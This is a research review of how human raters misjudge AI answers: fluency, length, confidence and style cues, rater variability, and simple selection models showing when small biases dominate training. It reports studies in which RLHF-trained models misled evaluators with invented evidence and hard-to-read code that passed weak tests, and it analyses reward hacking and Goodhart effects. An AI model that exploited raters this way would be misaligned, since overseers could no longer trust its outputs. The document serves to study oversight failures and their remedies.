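In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) ran the experiment closest to the two answers about winter. They had a language model write answers with deliberate flaws, then asked crowd workers and experts to compare them. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors.

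Fluency theory predicts this result, since bad grammar makes a text harder to read. But the result is just as likely if raters spot bad grammar at a glance and never notice the false statement. Some raters may also have noticed both and minded the grammar more. Researchers could start to separate these explanations by asking raters afterwards which errors they saw.

Wu and Aji proposed scoring accuracy separately from other qualities instead of giving one overall score. According to *Style Over Substance*, this greatly improved evaluations by language models, particularly on factual accuracy, but didn't significantly improve those by crowd workers. Asking raters separately about accuracy doesn't give them knowledge they lack.

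### Length, stated confidence and hard questions

Several newer experiments test how people use AI answers that may be wrong. The participants are users rather than paid raters, but they make a similar judgment.

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) describes an experiment that varied the length of a chatbot's answers. People gave the correct response 71% to 81% of the time, depending on length, when the chatbot was right, but only 25% to 54% of the time when it was wrong. Medium-length answers led to better judgments than short ones overall, and long answers brought no comparable benefit.

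Length therefore mattered more when the chatbot was wrong (a range of 29 points) than when it was right (10 points). But the results don't fit a simple rule that people trust longer answers more. Hosking and colleagues also found a peak, but in overall quality scores, not accuracy. Their raters preferred longer answers until they became repetitive. Neither study shows that ease of reading was responsible, because a longer answer not only takes more effort to read but also gives more reasons and contains more places where a careful reader could notice a mistake.

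The usual worry is that raters treat confidence as a sign of knowledge, as people do with confident advisers. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment, completed by 1,364 people, in which the model's answer came with an explicitly stated confidence level. The table shows people's answers before and after they saw the model's.

| What people saw | Their accuracy, before and after | Their own confidence, before and after |
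|---|---|---|
| The model's answer | 63.0%, 69.0% | 66.7%, 77.7% |
| The model's answer and its confidence | 62.4%, 69.9% | 68.5%, 84.5% |

People in both groups became more accurate, by 6 to 7.5 points. Their confidence rose by 11 points if they saw only the answer and by 16 if they also saw how sure the model was. Seeing the model's confidence made people more confident without making them much more accurate. This cue had a clear effect, but the effect is unrelated to how easily people read the answer. It also doesn't show how a confident *tone* affects raters, who rarely see the model's confidence as a number.

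One result from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) looks alarming out of context. When the model gave no explanation or sources, people agreed with 78.2% of its wrong answers and 67.2% of its right ones. They were also more confident about the wrong answers and spent less time on them.

The researchers attribute the result to their choice of questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. The wrong answers presumably matched what many people already believed, as the orbit story does. With easier questions, the pattern would probably reverse. An experiment on rater error can therefore find a large or small effect depending on which questions the researchers choose, and the percentage means little without knowing how they chose them.

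### Raters before and after training

These experiments don't train a model on people's judgments, so they can't show whether such training makes a model better at fooling people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to test this directly by training small models with RLHF and comparing how well people judged the models' output before and after.

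In the reading task, the model saw a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, were native English speakers hired through the freelancing site Upwork. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and they could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it on their own test cases. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and paid evaluators more for correct judgments.

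The researchers used two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's ratings of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models. For the programming task, the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, to imitate how the students checked programs.

| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
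|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training barely made the models more correct, but evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, since evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

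The reading evaluators had an error rate of over 40% even before the model was trained, when guessing would have given 50%. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which hardly anyone can read in three minutes. Evaluators who can't check the passage have to rely on the argument, and training had made the model's arguments more consistent and their invented evidence more convincing.

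Fluency might explain part of this, since a coherent argument is easier to follow. But the untrained model's arguments sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which gave evaluators good reason to distrust those arguments. Wen and colleagues didn't measure how easy the arguments were to follow, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

In programming, the trained model's incorrect programs were harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer separate functions, yet more evaluators judged them correct. If evaluators were influenced mainly by ease of reading, they should have trusted these programs less. Wen and colleagues think evaluators gave up on following the code and relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs passed, and this explanation does not depend on a feeling of ease.

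### The re-run of the training experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) set out to build on this work but became suspicious when their trained model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They found that the training code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, so it couldn't reward a correct answer over a wrong one that sounded just as good. It is not surprising if a model trained this way learns to be persuasive, since it can't learn to be right.

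Chandna and colleagues then repeated the version that used Chatbot Arena votes, giving both models the full story. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned very little, though its accuracy didn't fall while its reward rose. So the original result seems to have depended both on the missing text and on the older model or other details of the setup.

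The re-run covered only one of the three training setups and included no human evaluators. For programming, Chandna and colleagues made only a few checks, which found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. This may have pushed the model towards writing dense, unreadable programs. They don't dispute that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead people, and they describe the risk as plausible.

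Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was part of the design, because real evaluators can't check long documents in the time they have. This is a reasonable description of some rating work. But they didn't mention the cuts to the stories in their paper, and they wrongly presented the experiment as a test of standard training.

The human results still stand, because the evaluators did accept more of the trained models' false output, whatever produced it. The experiment shows that readers under time pressure can be much worse at judging some wrong answers than others, but it is now weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people.

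### Chatbot Arena votes

Chatbot Arena provides a much larger record of preferences. A user types a request, sees answers from two models and votes for one. The site then ranks the models with the Bradley-Terry formula, treating each vote as a match between two players.

In 2024 LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, added measures of style to the formula. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) gives the method. With length alone, the probability that model A's answer beats model B's is

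σ(s(A) − s(B) + γz),

where s is a model's strength, z is the difference in the answers' lengths divided by their total length, then put on a standard scale, and γ is the weight that length gets. Dividing by the total means that 40 tokens against 20 counts as a big difference and 520 against 500 as a tiny one.

With length and formatting both in the formula, the weights were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit of z is one standard deviation, then when two models are equally strong, an answer that is one standard deviation longer on this scale wins about 56% of the time. That advantage is modest, but it was enough to change the rankings. GPT-4o-mini fell from joint 6th to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

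This can't measure how far style fools voters, though many people read it that way. Suppose a model's longer answers really are better, by an amount a for each unit of z, and length itself also sways voters by an amount b. The regression then estimates roughly a + b. The model's strength, s, doesn't remove a, because it covers only the average quality of the model's answers, not which of them are better than usual. A weight of 0.249 could come entirely from better answers, entirely from a liking for length, or from any mixture of the two.

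Even b isn't necessarily a mistake. Some users want detail, and they follow the site's instructions when they vote for the more detailed answer. A vote would be an error only if the user wanted the correct answer and chose a longer, wrong one. The formula doesn't measure correctness, so it can't identify those votes.

The formatting results show how leaving out a variable can mislead. The weight for lists was 0.111 when the formula left out length, but fell to 0.031 once LMSYS added it, because long answers contain more lists. Adding a good measure of correctness might shrink the weight for length in the same way. LMSYS acknowledged this problem, giving the example of a worked explanation that makes an answer both longer and better, and said it hoped to run randomised trials.

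*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, 2025), an April 2025 update that was still observational, added emojis and emotional tone to the analysis. The weight for length barely changed, at 0.238. This is reassuring about the correlation, though both figures come from the same website.

Very cheerful answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time in the raw votes, but tone had only a small weight once the formula included the models' strength and the answers' length and formatting. Most of the advantage probably arose because the models that write cheerfully are also popular for other reasons. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues think this is because some users ask the chatbot to insult them.

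Developers have sometimes aimed for these votes directly. The site's operators said Meta should have made clear that it had customised its experimental Llama 4 model for human preference (quoted by the blogger Willison, 2025). Chen and colleagues found that this model dropped in the rankings when they controlled for style and sentiment. So style contributed to its success, although this doesn't show that voters were choosing worse answers.

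Other rankings have adopted similar corrections. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. Loading time has nothing to do with correctness, so it would be a useful test of whether irrelevant cues affect ratings, particularly if the company varied it at random.

None of these records tests fluency. Length and lists may make an answer easier or harder to read depending on the reader, and users don't report how easy an answer felt to read.

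### Papers that simulate biased raters

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk model what would happen if stressful working conditions changed what raters prefer, but they collect no ratings. Suppose a fraction f of the ratings come from raters under strain, and strain raises their probability of choosing a certain kind of answer by δ. The overall probability then rises by fδ. If strain affects 20% of the ratings and raises the probability in those by 15 percentage points, the overall probability rises by 3 points. This changes the difference in reward between two otherwise equally popular answers by about 0.12.

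Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also show that having many raters may help less than it seems. Suppose 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 under shared conditions, and ratings within each group correlate at 0.1. Together, the 1,000 raters then provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. This makes any bias harder to measure, though no larger. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say, all these inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

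Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's most direct prediction is that the longer raters work with distressing material, the more they will prefer unconditional emotional validation. Only a company with records of its own raters could test this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also plan to look for signs of rater strain in public models' answers, but those signs could have other causes, such as a company deliberately making its chatbot warm.

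Horter and colleagues ran their experiments on models trained with their invented 3:1 preference for biased answers. On the larger of their two sets of questions, the original model was right 42.4% of the time. Ordinary training on the biased examples reduced its accuracy to about 1.8%. With their remedy, which uses a language model to identify suspect ratings and gives those ratings less weight, accuracy was 67.6%.

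The measured fall to 1.8% shows how training can exaggerate a bias. Raters who preferred the wrong answer 75% of the time would have produced a model that was wrong 98% of the time.

The remedy depended on the language model recognising the bias. The trained model's score was over 80 percentage points higher than with ordinary training for the 21 types of bias that the language model identified with more than 85% accuracy, but at most 1 point higher for the four types it could barely identify. The smaller set of questions included anchoring and the Linda mistake but not fluency, and neither set measured how people feel when they read.

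### Repeating human evaluations

ReproHum is a project in which different laboratories repeat published human evaluations of machine-written text. In *ReproHum*, van Miltenburg, Braggaar and colleagues (2024) repeated a 2022 study in which two people rated 300 scientific definitions on a four-point scale for "fluency", here meaning the quality of the language. The 2022 study gave its raters examples but no definition of the term, which an earlier survey found researchers in that field using for fifteen different things.

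The two new raters ranked the three systems in the same order as before, and the best system again did significantly better than the other two. But the new raters agreed with each other less than the original pair had (0.52 compared with 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the gap between the best and worst systems fell from d = 1.88 in the original study to d = 0.88 in the replication.

van Miltenburg and colleagues then rated definitions themselves. Two of them rated all 300, and their ratings gave a gap of 1.72, close to the original. The definitions and instructions hadn't changed, so the difference between 0.88 and 1.72 came from the choice of raters. Across all ten new raters, the correlation between any two ranged from 0.38 to 0.84.

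One of the first two raters agreed least with the others, but accidentally rated three of the lists twice and gave very similar scores both times (0.85). The disagreement therefore doesn't seem to come from carelessness. This person apparently had a consistent idea of good writing that other people didn't share. Collecting more ratings from the same person wouldn't average that out, though ratings from more people might.

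The repeat covers only three systems, which differed a lot in quality, so it can't show how well subtler results hold up. It suggests that a study with two raters may rank systems correctly and still misjudge the size of the difference by a factor of two. The same concern applies to Wen and colleagues' study, which had only ten programming students, although nine of them made more errors after the model's training. Hosking and colleagues drew on a larger pool, but their study is still the one that most needs repeating, with the claims held constant, a question about how easy each answer was to read, and enough time to check the facts.

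## What the argument about exploitable raters needs from psychology

The argument that AI systems will exploit their raters could be sound even if most of the named psychology findings were wrong. But without those findings, or direct measurements in their place, nobody can predict which answers will fool raters, how much harm will follow or what would prevent it.

The argument has five premises, and each needs different evidence.

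| Premise | Evidence that would support it | Does it need a named psychology finding? |
|---|---|---|
| Raters make systematic errors | Any stable error in raters' judgments | No |
| The errors follow a cue that the model can control | Experiments that change the cue and keep the claims the same | No, but a finding can suggest which cues to test |
| Training selects for that cue | Comparisons of models before and after training | No |
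| The loss is large | The effect of the cue on raters, compared with the effect of quality | Only as a rough guide to size |
| Correction doesn't keep up | Trials of remedies on raters | Often, because the right remedy depends on the cause |

The first premise is easy to support. People who check summaries and miss half of the critical errors are making a systematic mistake, because a missed error always favours the flawed text.

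The second premise is harder to support, because many rating errors have causes that a chatbot can't influence. Raters may judge badly at the end of a long shift, for example, but a chatbot can't control when they read its answers. It can vary its tone, and Hosking and colleagues' test of assertive answers is the best direct evidence, though not conclusive, that tone makes raters miss errors.

No experiment on people alone can support the third premise, because it requires the reward model to learn the cue and the chat model to produce answers that differ in that cue. Neither depends on why raters like the cue, so a company could train a model to exploit a bias that no psychologist has described.

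### An optimiser needs only one error

The best reason to think that replication hardly matters is that training can exploit whichever biases raters have. A psychologist measures the average effect of one bias on a few dozen statements, whereas training searches a huge range of possible answers and keeps whatever raters approve of. If invented statistics sway raters but fluency doesn't, training will produce answers with invented statistics.

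In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) make a version of this argument about AI systems that do safety research. They argue that training on human approval concentrates a system's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They add that AI systems may make mistakes unlike any that people make, so reviewers' experience with human work may not help. Their argument assumes that reviewers have blind spots, but it doesn't depend on which ones.

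A low error rate on ordinary answers doesn't refute this. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post about using debates between AI systems to help human judges, distinguishes the questions people normally meet from those that trained systems steer them towards. Suppose raters misjudge 1% of ordinary answers. If training makes the model produce mostly the kind of answer they misjudge, the same raters will be wrong most of the time.

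All this makes some exploitation plausible, but it doesn't predict where it will occur or how much. The same reasoning applies to almost any imperfect measure, including measures that work well in practice. A company needs to know which answers its raters overrate, and by how much, to decide whether to stop training early, hire experts or abandon a type of rating.

A small calculation in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows that the effect of selecting outputs by a flawed score depends on how common the overrated outputs are. It starts with a model whose outputs have an average true value of 0.31 and compares two flawed scoring methods. The first overrates poor outputs that are rare. Picking the highest-scoring output from a growing number of samples first raises the true value to about 0.68, then drives it towards 0.10. The second method overrates a poor output that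 is already common, so selection lowers the true value from the start. A company should select moderately with the first method and not at all with the second, but it couldn't tell which case it was in if it knew only that its score had an exploitable error.

### Picking the best of 1,000 answers

A simple model shows when a small bias matters. Suppose a rater scores each answer as

score = quality + b × cue,

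where quality and the cue are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The cue could be polish or length. The weight b is the effect of one standard deviation of the cue on the score, relative to one standard deviation of quality. A company generates 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24. This falls between the values DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014) calculate in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* for 500 draws (3.04) and 10,000 draws (3.85). The scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + b²), so the winning score averages 3.24√(1 + b²). On average, quality contributes 1/(1 + b²) of that score and the cue contributes the rest. The winner's expected quality is therefore 3.24/√(1 + b²), and its expected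 cue level is 3.24b/√(1 + b²).

With b = 0.2, quality rises by about 3.18 standard deviations and the cue by 0.64. With a perfect judge, quality would rise by 3.24, so the bias removes only about 2% of the possible gain. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyses a more general version of this model, in which answers have many features, and also finds that the biased judge loses a fixed share of the possible gain. The paper presents its model as a simplification for building intuition, and these numbers are best read the same way.

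If all 1,000 answers are equally wrong, selection can't improve quality. The scores then differ only because of the cue, and the winner has 3.24 standard deviations more of it than average. The raters' bias is as weak as before, but selection now picks the most polished of the 1,000 answers.

Most real cases fall in between, because raters can judge quality, but not well. To allow for this, let the score be a × quality + b × cue, where a measures how well raters judge quality.

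| Weight on quality (a) | Weight on the cue (b) | Rise in quality | Rise in the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.24 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 3.18 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.45 | 2.90 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 3.24 |

Only the ratio of b to a affects the result. A cue with a tiny effect in the laboratory can therefore dominate training if raters can hardly tell good answers from bad ones, while a cue with a large effect may do little damage if mistakes are obvious. In the last row, the 1,000 answers included good ones, but raters couldn't recognise them.

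Training doesn't pick one answer from 1,000, but it can have the same effect. With this score as the reward in Shapira and colleagues' formula, where β is the strength of training, average quality rises by βa and the cue by βb, so the two rise in the same ratio as before. Unlike with selection, a weak bias has only a small effect when β is fixed. With β = 3.18 and b = 0.2, the cue rises by only 0.64 even if raters can't see quality. However, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) notes that developers often adjust β during training so that the model moves a set distance from where it started. If raters can't see quality, all of that movement goes into raising the cue, as it does with selection.

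### How well people see the truth

The best estimate of how well people can tell true claims from false ones comes from research on news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 303 effects from 67 articles, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by d = 1.12 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.22). They erred slightly more often by doubting true news than by believing false news. In the studies with data on individuals, about 80% of participants rated true items higher than false ones on average.

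That effect is about three times the corrected effect of repetition on belief. As a crude illustration, setting b/a to 0.33 in the selection model makes quality rise by about 3.1 and the cue by 1.0. If raters could judge AI answers as well as people judge news, biases of the size psychologists usually find wouldn't do much harm.

They often can't, though. Most of the false items in these studies came from fact-checking websites, and false news tends to have recognisable features, such as being sensational, surprising or politically slanted. A wrong answer about the Earth's orbit has none of these. In three papers that used headlines collected automatically as they appeared, instead of ones selected by fact-checkers, people were worse at telling true from false and erred towards believing too much.

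People also bring relevant knowledge to the news, such as roughly what politicians do and which outlets to distrust. A rater who reads a proof in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics may have no comparable knowledge, so *a* could be close to zero. On questions that most people get wrong, it could even be negative, as when people agreed with more of a chatbot's wrong answers than its right ones.

Training on approval can also make a model's errors harder to spot, because the model gradually stops making the mistakes that raters notice. The false headlines in an experiment don't change in response to participants in this way. A measurement of raters' ability taken before training will therefore overestimate how well they can spot the errors that remain.

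### Rare tricks, related cues and curved effects

The model assumes that extreme values of the cue are very rare, that the cue is unrelated to quality, and that each extra unit of the cue raises the score by the same amount. Any of these assumptions could be false for real answers.

Extreme values matter most. Suppose 1 answer in 500 contains a trick, such as a convincing fake citation, that is unrelated to the answer's quality but adds 10 points to its score. Everything else is as before, with b = 0.2. Picking the best of 10 answers raises quality by about 1.5, and picking the best of 100 by about 2.0. Picking the best of 1,000 raises it by only 0.9, because the 1,000 answers usually include at least one with the trick, and that answer gets picked whatever its quality. An experiment that used 50 answers would miss the trick about nine times out of ten.

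Theorists describe such errors as heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the largest of n values grows like the square root of log n under a bell curve, but can grow like the square of log n or faster with heavier tails. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when the gap between a measure and the real goal follows a bell curve. When the gap follows a power law, which has very heavy tails, pushing the measure higher can make the real outcome worse.

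In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) work out how the quality of the chosen answer changes as the number of answers grows, when errors are independent of quality. With bell-curve errors, quality keeps rising. With somewhat heavier tails it levels off, and with very heavy tails it eventually returns to the average of all the answers, which is no better than picking one at random.

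So far, the evidence on real reward models is fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores two public reward models gave to thousands of texts were consistent with thin tails. Gui and colleagues tested 65 pairings of a reward model with a task that had checkable answers. Failures at the highest scores were rare and occurred only in code generation. But each question had only 32 answers, and they note that results from one pool of answers can't rule out a failure in a larger pool. Both studies also tested reward models, not people, so they don't show how often a human rater meets an answer with a very persuasive trick.

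In another experiment, Gui and colleagues used 256 answers to each maths problem and showed the reward models only the answers, without the questions. With one of the four reward models and one of the two sets of problems, the highest-scoring answer out of 256 was correct about 6 percentage points less often than the highest-scoring answer out of 4. The failure mostly went away when the researchers put a placeholder where the question should be, so the cause may have been the unusual format rather than the missing information. A list of human biases would not have led anyone to predict that.

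The assumption that the cue and quality are independent is also doubtful, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems not to hold in practice. If longer answers are better, a bias towards length partly selects for quality. If confident answers are more often wrong, a bias towards confidence does more harm. With a correlation of ρ between the cue and quality, the winner's expected quality is proportional to a + bρ. With a = 1, b = 0.2 and ρ = −0.5, quality still rises by 3.18. With a = 0.1 and the same b and ρ, selection doesn't raise quality, and a stronger bias would make the winner worse on average than a random answer.

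Raters' errors could also easily be larger for bad answers than for good ones, since a writer who doesn't need to be right has more freedom to be persuasive. If so, the highest scores go mostly to bad answers that raters greatly overrated. Gui and colleagues prove that selecting answers by score can then do worse than picking at random, even when the errors follow a bell curve. In one of their simulations where this happened, the score still put pairs of answers in the right order about 83% of the time, so a company that checked only how often its raters picked the better of two answers would have missed the problem.

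Finally, the effect of a cue may not be linear. Hosking and colleagues' raters preferred longer answers only until the answers became repetitive. Training on such ratings doesn't reward adding length beyond that point, which limits the damage. A cue whose effect grows with use would be worse, for instance if readers ignore one invented source but find ten convincing.

### From the laboratory to rating work

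Using a laboratory result in this model means assuming that b is roughly the same for raters as it was in the laboratory. There are reasons to expect b to be smaller for raters, but the ratio of b to a could still be larger.

Most truth experiments use short trivia statements and give people nothing else to judge. A long answer gives reasons, which a rater can check against each other. That should reduce the influence of a cue like familiarity, and repetition does affect belief in news headlines less than belief in trivia. But a long answer also contains more claims than anyone has time to check, so raters may judge its quality less accurately too. If a (raters' sensitivity to quality) falls more than b (the cue's effect), the bias becomes more harmful even though its measured effect is smaller.

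Students are probably more easily swayed than paid raters. Credibility cues had about twice the effect on students as on other people, and repetition had only a small effect on professional content moderators. Companies can also select raters, train them and give them feedback, which psychologists usually don't do with participants. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe reports of low pay, high volumes and insecure contracts across data work. Most of that evidence concerns people who label harmful content, and much less of it concerns people who compare AI answers. The same workers may do both jobs, but public records don't show how often.

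Participants in an experiment also usually see a cue for half an hour, whereas a rater may see the same style of answer for months. Raters might learn to ignore the style, or they might come to treat it as the normal look of a good answer. To learn to ignore it, they would need to find out when it had misled them, and they seldom do. Companies could investigate this with records they already have. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest using the times of ratings to look for drift within a working session, and the same method could show whether a preference for long or polished answers grows over the day.

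The most serious problem may be the limited range of cues that experiments test. Experimenters usually compare two levels, such as faint and clear print. Selection can push a cue 3.24 standard deviations above its average, a level that only about 6 in 10,000 of the original answers reach. Experiments on ordinary text don't show how people react to text that extreme.

The effect of fluency might weaken beyond the tested range. Even very faint print changed belief only slightly, and a chatbot's answers are already in clear print and good English, so there is little room to make them easier to read. Confidence and invented detail have no such limit, and a model can always add another precise-looking figure.

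### More raters and other corrections

Averaging more raters' judgments reduces independent noise but not a bias that all the raters share. If each rater's noise has standard deviation s, averaging k raters cuts it to s/√k, so 100 raters reduce it to a tenth.

Take the selection model with b = 0.2 and add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each rater's score.

| Can raters see quality? | Raters per answer | Rise in quality | Rise in the cue |
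|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (a = 1) | 1 | 2.27 | 0.45 |
| Yes (a = 1) | 100 | 3.16 | 0.63 |
| No (a = 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.64 |
| No (a = 0) | 100 | 0 | 2.90 |

Averaging raters' scores mostly helps when the raters can see quality, but it makes the problem much worse when they can't, because it removes the random error that had weakened the effect of their shared bias on which answers were selected. A company that hires more raters with the same blind spot for a hard task may end up selecting wrong answers that are more polished.

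Averaging removes biases that differ in direction from one person to the next. If half the raters reward a chatty tone and the rest penalise it equally, the tone has no effect on the average score. But repetition makes most people more trusting of a claim, so its effect remains in the average.

Extra ratings have another benefit, because a reward model trained on too little data can turn random mistakes into fixed ones. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), picking from more answers sometimes made the true reward rise and then fall. The pattern was more pronounced when the reward model had learned from noisy labels or from less data. Once the reward model has learned a mistake, a system can exploit it even if no rater has a consistent bias.

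AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists as open questions whether it helps to pool raters' judgments, let raters discuss their choices, give them more time or weight their judgments by confidence. Confidence weighting looks risky for hard questions, since people can be more confident about the answers they get wrong. The agenda also points out that non-experts can sometimes judge an expert's trustworthiness from tone and crispness. Removing every such cue could therefore make raters less accurate, unless the company gives them something better to judge by.

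A company can make some corrections only for biases that have already been identified, because the corrections require labelled examples of each bias. Horter and colleagues used a language model to spot biased ratings in their larger dataset. They first had to give it 20 labelled examples of each type of bias, because for some types it tended to pick the wrong answer as the biased one.

Other corrections depend only on how often raters err. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a debate in which one AI system defends a claim and another attacks it. The attacker may overrule a small fraction of the human judgments, so the defender wins only if its case holds up even when those judgments are wrong. This works whatever causes the bias, as long as people's error rate stays below that fraction on the questions the debate produces. It is hard to see how anyone could measure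 that rate on questions with no known answers, as a commenter on the post objects.

A successful trial of a remedy may not predict how well it will work later. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which simple methods seemed to help people check AI answers. They report that part of that success probably came from evaluators knowing things the models didn't. In the selection model, that knowledge would increase *a*, but the advantage shrinks as models improve.

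How far correction falls behind also depends on what happens after a mistake. If a chatbot gives the orbit explanation to thousands of people, some of them will know it is wrong, and the company can fix it. Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing corrects errors in most fields, but they argue that it can't be relied on for deciding whether a powerful AI system is safe to release, because the first serious mistake could be catastrophic. They give psychology as a field where such correction works less well, citing the Open Science Collaboration's replications.

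Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying tasks that experts can judge easily and other people can't. The experts supply the right answers, so researchers can measure how often non-experts are fooled and which remedies help. If the researchers also varied one cue at a time, they could estimate a and b for the same raters on the same answers, instead of taking either number from experiments on trivia.
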